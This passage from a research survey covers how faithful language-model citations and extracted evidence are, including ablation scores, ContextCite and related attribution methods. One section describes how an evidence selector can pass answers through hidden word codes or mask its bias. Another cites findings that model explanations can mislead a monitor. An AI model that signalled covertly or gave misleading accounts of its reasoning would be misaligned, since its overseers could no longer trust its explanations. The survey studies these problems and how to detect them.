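In the variant that worked best, the model Gemini planned and wrote the sentences in one step. For questions with long answers, the citations averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for a method that cites whole documents. Human judges found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of the sentences, up from 87.6%, and checking took them 35 seconds rather than 59. For summaries, checking took less than half as long, but the share of fully supported sentences fell from 89.3% to 79.9%.

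This fall is partly because Slobodkin and colleagues mark the selected passages but leave the surrounding text in place, so the model can still draw on it. Of 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details often came from text right beside the marked passage. Removing the surrounding text would prevent this, but could make the selected passages harder to understand. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), for example, describes a passage cut so finely that the name "Alberic III" was separated from the relationship in question. Citing passages of the best size instead of very short ones improved citation quality by a median of 40%.

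Later systems set stricter limits on what the model can use when writing the answer. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about a patient's health record. It drafts an answer with citations, then rewrites it using only the cited sentences. In *MegaMem* (2026), the answering model receives only a limited set of retrieved passages. A separate module then removes documents that don't directly support the finished answer, which cuts the average number of documents shown from 5.00 to 2.31. The shorter list is easier to check, but the model also read passages from the removed documents, which may have influenced its answer.

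*LAQuer* (2025) lets readers select the words they doubt and get evidence for those alone. It notes that a citation for a whole sentence, as in the system of Slobodkin and colleagues, is too broad for a reader who doubts one detail.

### How a selector can signal the answer

If the answering model really receives nothing else, one can write a select-then-answer model as

answer = A(Q, S(Q, C))

where S is the selector, A is the answering model, Q is the question and C is the context. The context affects the answer only through the selection. But the selector has read all of C, and may already have settled on an answer. It can then pass this on through its choice of words.

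Suppose one passage says "Einstein was born in Ulm and later moved to Berlin", and another says "Planck was born in Kiel and later moved to Berlin". The table shows three ways to select evidence.

| Question | Answer | Honest selection | Crude code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Einstein born in Berlin? | No | "born in Ulm" | "Einstein was" | "born in Ulm and" |
| Was Planck born in Kiel? | Yes | "born in Kiel" | "Planck" | "born in Kiel" |

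In the crude code, one word means yes and two words mean no. In the disguised code, a final "and" means no. The answering model can get every answer right from either code without using the place names. A reader would notice the crude code, but would probably mistake the disguised one for good evidence with a stray word at the end.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a similar code for film reviews, in which the selector passes on the first word of a positive review and the first two words of a negative one. Such a code can emerge without being programmed when the selector and the answering model train together, because it gives accurate answers and a penalty on length favours it. Some researchers add a third model that tries to answer from the unselected words, which pushes the selector to include all the relevant text. Zheng and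 colleagues point out that the selector could include all that text and still include the code.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this in real systems by training a classifier to predict a system's answers from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' method on IMDB reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the answering model used the positions. A selector that wasn't encoding the answer could produce the same result if, say, the verdict tended to appear in a different place in negative reviews than in positive ones.

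A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes on only the word "disappointed". The answering model then reasonably answers "negative". The evidence is faithful to the answering model, but it hides the selector's bias, which determined the answer. This seems more worrying than the codes because the evidence looks normal.

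Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable selectors are. They replaced single words in film review sentences with close synonyms and kept the cases where the answer stayed the same. In one model, 33.5% of these replacements changed the selection, often at words some distance from the replaced one. Graduate students who tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. These results show that the selectors were hard to understand, but not that they were signalling.

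### Attempts to prevent signalling

When the selector and the answering model are trained separately, as in FRESH, training does not reward the selector for developing a code that the answering model can read. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on IMDB, the positions of FRESH's selected words predicted only 54.2% of its answers. But the selection still relies on scores from a model trained to answer from the full text, so a case like "Iran" remains possible. Jain and colleagues concede that their method does not readily show why it selected a particular extract.

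Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, use an answering model trained to predict from any subset of the input, not just from the selector's choices. This training doesn't teach the model that a two-word selection means "no", so it will do badly on "Einstein was", which can expose the crude code. If the same model also gives the final answers, the "and" in the disguised code loses its effect. The model would still predict a negative review from "disappointed", since the word is usually evidence of one.

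*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that a selector can create a false link between the selected text and the answer even when the original data contain no such link. It proposes using attacks to find these links, then training the answering model not to learn them.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model answers from the full context before a selector picks the evidence. The same model must then give the same answer from that evidence alone. The selector cannot influence the original answer, but the evidence shows only what is enough for that answer, and the model may have relied on something else. Zheng and colleagues prefer evidence that comes before the answer, and object that a model may behave arbitrarily on text with missing words. Jacovi and Goldberg partly address this by including randomly cut texts in training. The network of Bassan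 and colleagues is also trained on cut texts, but these are its own selections, so it could in principle learn to use the pattern of mask tokens as a code.

### When the answering model already knows the answer

A language model that answers the question can also use what it learned in training. Given the question about Einstein and only the words "Einstein was", it needs no code, because its training probably taught it that he was born in Ulm. This problem did not arise with beer ratings, because the answering model could learn a particular reviewer's opinion only from the selected words.

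*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts the model to answer a question using only the verified answers to smaller questions. However, Chen, Hua and Xiao's test of 12 models showed that such instructions don't guarantee compliance. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently override a document despite being told to report only its contents, and attributes this to alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe.

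The answering model can also misread good evidence. In *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), models given the right figure or table sometimes reversed relationships it stated explicitly, or added unsupported claims. Cutting the evidence to two relevant sentences let one model answer a question correctly, but minimal evidence did not reliably help with another.

A model is less likely to answer from memory when the documents are private. It is unlikely to have learned an individual patient's test results in training, so it has to get them from the selected sentences. It may still use general medical knowledge to explain what the results mean, and the selected sentences will not show where that knowledge came from.

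## Testing evidence by keeping only it or taking it away

In most question-answering systems the model reads the whole context, so the design doesn't guarantee that it used the evidence shown. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means changing the context and running the same model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two ablation scores that researchers still commonly use. They introduced them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer.

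### Two scores from three runs

R, C and Q again stand for the model's answer (right or wrong), the context and the question. E is the evidence, and C∖E is the context without it. The scores are

sufficiency = p(R | C, Q) − p(R | E, Q)

comprehensiveness = p(R | C, Q) − p(R | C∖E, Q)

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.85 with the evidence alone and 0.30 with the evidence removed. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Good evidence has a low sufficiency score, because the model should stay confident in its answer when it sees only the evidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because its confidence should fall when the evidence is removed. A negative score on either measure means that the model became more confident in its answer after text was removed. Confusingly, a high sufficiency score means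 that the evidence was not sufficient, so some later papers reverse the direction of the score.

Neither score means much without knowing how long the evidence is. Using the whole context as evidence would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had each method rank the words by importance, then took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% as evidence in turn and averaged the results.

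They also scored random rankings. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, ranking words by the model's attention gave a sufficiency score of 0.122 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.037, while random rankings got 0.122 and 0.034. On film reviews, random rankings had a much worse sufficiency score of 0.330, so a score of 0.12 would be respectable there, even though it is no better than random on FEVER. A method called LIME did far better on FEVER, with 0.014 for sufficiency and 0.212 for comprehensiveness. It may have had an advantage because it estimates each word's importance by deleting words and running the model again, which is close to what the tests do.

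*ICE* (2026) criticises ERASER for reporting scores without statistical tests, so that a score that looks good could be noise. This criticism seems fair. *ICE* also states that ERASER lacks random baselines, which is wrong, since DeYoung and colleagues report the average of ten random rankings for every dataset.

### Texts unlike anything the model has read

A text with half its words missing is unlike the texts in a model's training data. If the answer changes, it may be because the text is unusual rather than because the model needed the missing words.

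Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection more carefully. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in output. But the model never learned how to respond to texts with words removed, so its response depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of its parameters. People expect an importance score to show what the model learned from data, but here the score partly reflects those accidents.

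One example is a BERT model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Replacing a word with BERT's mask token tests its importance. But this training included no lone mask tokens, so the model's output for one is arbitrary. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the comprehensiveness score is 0.05. If a model trained from another random start gives the mask token 0.20, the score is 0.75, although both models learned the same thing about "good".

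Two studies can also report different scores for the same evidence just because they removed words differently. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured the models' accuracy. Ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models stayed most accurate when the researchers replaced words with mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to them. With BERT on film reviews, setting the numbers that represent a word to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words chosen using a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

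Hase and colleagues' remedy is to make cut-up texts familiar to the model by training on them. For every training text, they added a copy with the same correct answer but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. On cut-up texts it rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

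Scores for evidence also changed a lot. One of the tested methods tries random selections of words, using up to about 1,000 runs of the model, and keeps the selection with the best score. On SNLI, the task about the logical relation between two sentences, ordinary models were slightly more confident on average with only the selected words than with the full text. For models trained on cut-up texts, keeping only the selected words lowered confidence by 15.4 percentage points. On BoolQ, training on cut-up texts reduced comprehensiveness for evidence from the same kind of search from 55.8 to 31.6 points. It is evidently easy to make ordinary models more confident with odd fragments, which is a problem for any method that finds evidence by searching for a good score.

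This remedy works only for people who can retrain the model. The scores describe the retrained model, so they are useful if you plan to use that model but don't help with a chatbot that somebody else runs.

Another reply is to remove words only partly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) describes "soft" versions of both scores, which hide some of the numbers that represent each word, depending on the word's importance score. In the soft sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.9 would keep about 90% of its numbers and a word with 0.1 about 10%. A method that gives high scores to everything then leaves more of the text intact, and can look better for that reason alone, unless the scores are adjusted so that every method keeps the same amount on average. Soft removal also does little for distilled evidence, because if a word is either in the evidence or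 not, its score is 1 or 0, and soft removal is the same as hard removal.

Unusual input should be a smaller problem when a language model reads one intact paragraph instead of five, because short documents are normal. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that removing even a comma can change a language model's output, and that the output can differ between runs on identical input. The obvious control is to repeat the test while removing other text of the same length. If that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70 on average, only 0.40 of the 0.60 drop in the worked case comes from the choice of evidence. *ICE* builds this comparison into its tests. In every trial of one of its examples, removing or keeping the words that a method had highlighted gave worse results than doing the same with random words.

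### Answers the model already knows

A model that learned the answer in training will pass the sufficiency test with almost any evidence. The table extends the worked case with invented numbers for two models, one of which can answer correctly without any text.

| What the model reads with the question | Probability of the answer, model doesn't know it | Probability of the answer, model knows it |
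|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Evidence only | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One irrelevant sentence only | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Context without the evidence | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The evidence has a sufficiency score of 0.05 with both models, but with the second model the irrelevant sentence scores 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, which is almost as good. Such close scores are common with general-knowledge questions, as Flan-UL2's answers without documents showed. Noticing the problem requires the run in the last row.

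Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, include such a run in their scores, following a 2020 proposal by Carton and colleagues. As long as the evidence alone does not make the model more confident than the full context does, their normalised sufficiency amounts to

(p(R | E, Q) − p(R | Q)) / (p(R | C, Q) − p(R | Q))

This is the share of the context's contribution that the evidence preserves, so a high score is good here. The first model gets (0.85 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.94, and the second gets (0.85 − 0.84) / (0.90 − 0.84) = 0.17. The ratio is unstable when the context adds little. If the second model's value for the evidence alone were 0.87 instead of 0.85, its score would rise from 0.17 to 0.50. If the context adds nothing, the denominator is zero, and the best conclusion is probably that the answer did not depend on the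 context.

Comprehensiveness is less likely to mislead when a model has parametric knowledge of the answer. It is 0.60 for the first model and only 0.02 for the second. But the low score shows only that the second model didn't need the evidence. The model may still have taken the answer from the evidence when it was present, and relied on memory only when it was missing. The score can also be low when a fact occurs twice in the context, because removing one copy leaves the other.

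### What else the context could have contained

Bassan and colleagues distinguished sufficient reasons by what replaces the rest of the input. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (2026, earlier titled *Sufficiency is Relative*), Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath show that such choices can determine whether an explanation counts as sufficient. They define an explanation as sufficient if the model's output for the original input matches its output across other inputs that could have the same explanation. They prove that if the output varies among those inputs, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

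For example, suppose the evidence is "Einstein was born in Ulm", and the model answers "Ulm" unless the context goes on to call that statement a mistake. If one in a hundred of the imagined contexts includes such a correction, the model gives that answer 99% of the time. If half of them do, it gives that answer 50% of the time, even though the model and the evidence are the same. The choice of contexts affects the result unless the model answers "Ulm" in every context containing the sentence.

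The ERASER test also involves this choice, though implicitly. It uses only one alternative context, which contains just the evidence. This is convenient, but such a context is often unlikely.

Nguyen and colleagues let the model itself supply the alternatives. Their measure, SCSuff (for self-consistent sufficiency), has four steps:

1. The model answers the original question and explains its answer.
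2. The model reads the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. SCSuff compares the answers to the new inputs with the answer to the original one.

To pass SCSuff, a model that explains a diagnosis by the patient's irregular heartbeat would have to invent other patients who fit the same explanation, and then give them the same diagnosis. All the inputs are ordinary text rather than fragments. In an older kind of test, researchers insert a hint such as "the suggested answer is A" and check whether the explanation mentions it. These tests can detect only influences that the researchers thought of in advance. SCSuff avoids this limitation, and it agrees with the older tests where they apply.

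Explanations by language models were generally insufficient on this measure, meaning the same explanation often fitted inputs that the model answered differently. Larger and more accurate models did not do much better. The earlier abstract describes SCSuff as "uncorrelated" with size and accuracy, and the later one describes the correlation as weak. The model's internal state contained some information about which explanations would score highest and lowest, so developers may eventually be able to flag bad explanations without running the whole procedure.

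One possible weakness is answer leakage. If an explanation only states the answer, the model can write new inputs that have that answer and then give the same answer to each, which would earn a good score.

Model size does seem to help on a different test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, which is a way of showing what the decision depended on. Larger models succeeded more often. Finding one change that matters may be easier than writing an explanation that covers every similar case.

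### Whether models name the factors that matter

People often just ask a chatbot which parts of the input led to its answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested replies to this kind of question in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They gave language models 100 invented client profiles with 18 features each, such as age, income and financial goals. The models had to recommend one of 13 financial advisors and name the three features that most influenced the choice. In a second task, the models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules).

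The researchers then measured two things for each feature, in three trials each:

- **Necessity:** how often the output changed when they changed only that feature. For income, they swapped a low bracket for a high one. In the risk task, they deleted the passage.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the output stayed the same when they kept that feature and hid the others. The advisor list or the harmless request remained in place.

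These scores resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER, but they count changed outputs instead of measuring differences in probability. Unlike in ERASER, sufficiency here is high when the evidence is good.

A correlation of 1 would mean the models listed their three features in exactly the order of the measured scores, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. The third row of the table shows how often a feature the model left out scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it named.

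| | Advisors, necessity | Advisors, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's order | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Best unnamed feature beat the weakest named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

So the models' replies were informative but far from reliable, even though the prompt practically gave them a method for working out the right answer. It included instructions to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether that feature alone would determine the outcome.

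The figures for advisors may make the models look worse than they were. One of 15 unnamed features was enough to count as an omission, and with three trials each feature could only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so chance must have produced some of the omissions. The three features that the models named, without seeing the measurements, had an average necessity of 0.584. This was slightly higher than the 0.561 for the three best unnamed features, which Pawar and colleagues picked after seeing the measurements. In the risk task, the rates are low partly because each prompt had only three risky passages, so a model that named all three could not leave one out.

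Some mistakes looked systematic. The models named jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more, so these explanations would mislead a monitor about which risks mattered most. GPT-5.4 chose features better with more reasoning. The share of its advisor replies that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at high reasoning effort. The order in which it listed its three features did not improve as steadily.

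Necessity also depended on how large a change the researchers made. In the risk task, the feature that models named first had a necessity of 0.706 when the researchers replaced it with a contrasting passage, but 0.311 when they replaced it with the same risk in other words. The first number measures how much the rating depended on having that kind of risk in the prompt, and the second measures how much it depended on the wording.

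### Why faithfulness criteria disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same evidence in opposite orders, even when both work perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this with a small example that has four features, which can be thought of as sentences. With all four, the model gives its answer a probability of 1.00. The table compares three pairs of these sentences as evidence.

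| Evidence | Probability with only this pair | Probability without this pair | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Sentences 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sentences 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Sentences 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while sentences 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, measures the error when a method's importance scores for the sentences are used to predict the effect of removing them. Removing sentence 1 alone lowers the probability by 0.60, and removing sentences 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. A method whose scores match these numbers gets the best possible infidelity score, but it picks sentences 1 and 2, the worst pair by both other criteria.

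Shanklin and colleagues break down eight published criteria into three choices: which altered inputs to try, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria all define faithfulness as a match between an explanation and the model's behaviour, but test different claims. A highlighted passage may mean that the answer depended on it or that it was enough for the answer, and the highlighting doesn't show which. Anyone testing the evidence therefore has to decide first what it is meant to show.

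They illustrate the decision with credit refusals. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One proposed method divides joint effects equally, so it gives the first two factors 2 points each. A notice with room for two reasons would then list late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Equal division is a reasonable way to account for the points, but it would give the applicant no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if that figure was a clerical error.

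This argument seems right, and it also applies to question answering. A reader needs the sufficiency test to know whether the short evidence could replace the whole context, while an editor needs comprehensiveness to know which passage to correct to change a wrong answer. But not every disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. If two scores differ because one study used mask tokens and the other deleted words, the difference may be a measurement error, which considering the reader's needs won't remove.

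### What legal experts thought of the evidence

Comparing evidence with human judgement is simpler than any of these tests. Namazov and colleagues used both methods on a LEGAL-BERT model that predicts, from the facts of a case, whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They trained and tested the model on 3,146 cases, half of them with violations, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

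They extracted evidence with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC is Brinner and Zarrieß's mask-adjusting method. ISR tries several ways of scoring words on each text and keeps the short stretches whose removal changes the model's output most. A legal expert (Expert A) also chose evidence by hand, knowing that the Court had found a violation. A second legal expert (Expert B) then read only the extracts from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one.

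| Evidence from | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | Cases where Expert B found it neither supportive nor sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. Namazov and colleagues write that the model's reasons differ from those of experts despite strong faithfulness scores. That fits MaRC but not ISR, whose sufficiency was barely better than random. ISR did better on comprehensiveness, as expected, since it looks for the stretches of text whose removal does the most damage. ISR also did better than MaRC in a further test, in which the researchers removed the evidence and retrained the model, so the automatic tests did not agree with one another either.

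Expert B rejected most of the evidence as incomprehensible, since many extracts were scraps such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28". In one case, ISR selected mostly paragraph numbers and the words next to them. Expert A had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events clear. Expert A's evidence was also shorter than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), and Expert B judged it sufficient much more often. The exact proportions are uncertain with only ten cases and one judge, but the examples leave little doubt that a lawyer could not use the rejected evidence.

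Expert B judged only whether the evidence was plausible, which does not show that it was unfaithful. LEGAL-BERT may have relied on fragments around paragraph numbers, perhaps because they indicate the length or type of a case. The evidence would then be faithful despite being implausible, and the problem would be with the model. Or removing the fragments may have made the text strange enough to affect the prediction. Asking more lawyers would not show which explanation is correct.

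ERASER contains a clear example of the opposite case, in which evidence matches human choices but has little effect on the model. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well different rankings put the words that people had marked ahead of the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Ranking by attention scored 0.525 and random ranking 0.074. Yet the comprehensiveness score was 0.010 for attention and 0.000 for random ranking, so removing the words with the most attention hardly affected the answer. Selecting evidence by plausibility, which is measured by agreement with people, would therefore have favored words that the model barely depended on. The model did poorly on the task, with an F1 score of 0.471, so its answers may not have had good reasons behind them.

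Trying to make evidence more convincing can make it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, one prompt used rationales to guide the models' edits. The edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people marked, but they changed the models' decisions less often.

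## Finding the parts of the context that led to the answer

The tests in the previous section start with evidence that another method has chosen, but similar experiments can also be used to choose it. These experiments remove parts of the context, measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes, and show readers the parts whose removal lowered that probability most. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this task context attribution. Unlike grow-and-clip, it takes its measurements from the model that answered, so it can select different evidence for two models that give the same answer.

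### Leaving out one sentence at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each sentence in turn. The score of sentence sᵢ is

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C∖sᵢ, Q)

Each time, the model calculates how probable its original answer, R, would have been, rather than writing a new answer. If removing a sentence lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.09, the sentence scores ln(0.90/0.09) = 2.3. This score is comprehensiveness for a single sentence, on a logarithmic scale.

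A context with d sentences takes d + 1 runs of the model, one with the full text and then one with each sentence left out in turn. This can mean many runs, because the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, have 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In the text "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," the word "He" refers to Charlie. Removing the second sentence makes it refer to John.

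### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes about half of the sentences at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered:

1. Remove sentences at random, keeping each with probability 1/2. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
2. For each shortened context, calculate the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.
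4. Find the weights w₁ to w_d, and a constant b, for which b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d best predicts these logits. Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't.

The weights are the scores. The logit scale is useful because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. ContextCite therefore needs fewer measurements than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context with 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough. Normally, 32 measurements could not determine 98 weights, but here only two sentences mattered much. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well.

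In theory, the number of removals has to grow in proportion to k × log d, where d is the total number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Going from 98 to 980 sentences raises log d by only half, from 4.6 to 6.9. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) later cut the number of runs by up to 30% by using earlier results to decide what to remove next.

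Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate sentence scores in two ways. The top-k drop is how much the log-probability of the answer falls after removing the k highest-scoring sentences. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random removals. For each removal, they add up the scores of the remaining sentences. They then calculate the rank correlation, across all the removals, between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. A score of 1 means the sums put the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities.

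With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

The scores also helped Llama-3-8B check its own answers to 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the model whether each answer was correct, giving it either the whole context or only the top-scoring sources. Its probability of replying "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones much better with only those sources.

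The model's F1 score also rose when it answered again from the top sources, even though these sources had led to its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it because of irrelevant text. Answering again can correct that mistake, but it can't help if the model relied on the wrong passage. These experiments used 256 removals per answer. On HotpotQA, the model got the whole of every document that contained a top sentence, so the gains may be smaller with very short evidence.

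### Making leave-one-out cheaper

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) looked for ways to approximate leave-one-out with less computation. One way, which doesn't reduce accuracy, is to reuse earlier results. Language models process text from left to right, so what a model computes for the first 50 sentences doesn't depend on whether sentence 51 follows. Reusing these results halves the computation in theory and made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster in practice.

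AttriBoT can also test paragraphs before sentences. For a document of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out takes 101 runs. AttriBoT could remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two that matter most, and then test only the 20 sentences in them. This would take 11 runs on the full document and 21 on a fifth of it.

Using a smaller model to calculate how likely the large model's answer is saves more time. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family had a correlation of 0.94 with the original scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and scoring the context then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer.

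Using the smaller model could reduce faithfulness, though. It probably stores fewer facts, so it may depend on a passage that the large model didn't need. The high correlations don't rule this out, since most sentences in a long context affect neither model's answer.

In theory, the number of runs need not grow with the number of passages in the context. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fade a passage out gradually instead of deleting it, and use how the model's output first changes to predict the effect of removing the passage completely. Estimating every leave-one-out value to within an error ε takes a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. Each run takes more computation than usual, and the proof assumes that the complicated joint effects of fading several passages are small. Their only experiment used 12 passages and a model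 with one billion parameters, and they acknowledge that testing each passage directly might be faster at that size.

### Repeated facts and jointly necessary facts

Approximations that take less compute don't help when leave-one-out itself is misleading. Suppose a model knows nothing about Einstein, and two sentences in its context both state that he was born in Ulm. The model needs only one of them to answer "Ulm". In another context, one sentence names the director of *Parasite* and another gives his year of birth, and the model needs both to answer when the director was born. The table gives the probability of the original answer for each selection of sentences, assuming that it is always 0 or 1.

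| Sentences kept | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Measured as a difference in probability, the leave-one-out score of each sentence is 1 − 1 = 0 if either is enough and 1 − 0 = 1 if both are necessary. A linear fit over random removals compares the average with a sentence to the average without it:

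- Either is enough: (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5
- Both are necessary: (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5

On the logit scale, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in place of 1 and 0, both weights are 4.6. Leave-one-out gives both sentences about Ulm a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence, so a reader who trusts it will discard both. The linear fit doesn't show whether to keep one sentence or both.

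In this example, the two numbers together distinguish repetition from joint necessity. Each sentence has a weight of 0.5 in both cases, but the effect of removing one sentence is 0 if the two repeat a fact and 1 if both are needed. The two fits also have different constants, 0.25 for the repeated fact and −0.25 for the jointly necessary sentences, but ContextCite returns only the weights.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear fits to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they recommend testing the fit on a few extra removals. But over the four selections in the table, the rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases, which looks fairly good. More repetition also makes the weights smaller. If m sentences state the same fact, each gets a weight of 1/2^(m−1). For five sentences, that is only about 0.06, which LASSO's penalty could reduce to zero.

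Real documents often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places (2026)* describes a test on long documents with text and images, in which the researchers hid either one copy of a fact or all of them. In every condition, they could be confident that more than 22% of the correct answers stayed correct when one copy was hidden but not when all were. Hiding only one region would wrongly suggest that these answers didn't depend on the fact.

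Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, report a similar pattern for ContextCite. They gave Qwen3-32B six relevant passages with each question about cybersecurity. The three passages that ContextCite ranked highest alone gave 78% of the accuracy improvement that all six gave. Yet removing these three reduced the improvement by only 19%, presumably because the other three contained much of the same information.

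*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models (2026)* proposes that a passage should score zero if it adds nothing to the rest of the context. This is a sensible way to detect padding, but two identical sentences would both score zero because neither adds anything to the other. Keeping only passages with positive scores would then remove the fact that the duplicates state.

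A more informative remedy is to include joint effects in the formula. With v₁ and v₂ as before, v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂ fits the repeated fact exactly, with a weight of −1 for the pair, and v₁v₂ fits the jointly necessary facts, with a weight of +1. *SPEX (2025)* describes a method that searches for such effects in long texts. In one context of 128 sentences, the method picked out the three that people had marked as jointly important.

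Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the computation needed for the search by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a group of sentences has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too, and decision trees are good at learning this pattern. Their formulas predicted the effects of removals better than linear formulas, which stopped improving as the number of removals grew. The method still used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n sentences or words, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences.

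### Backward selection

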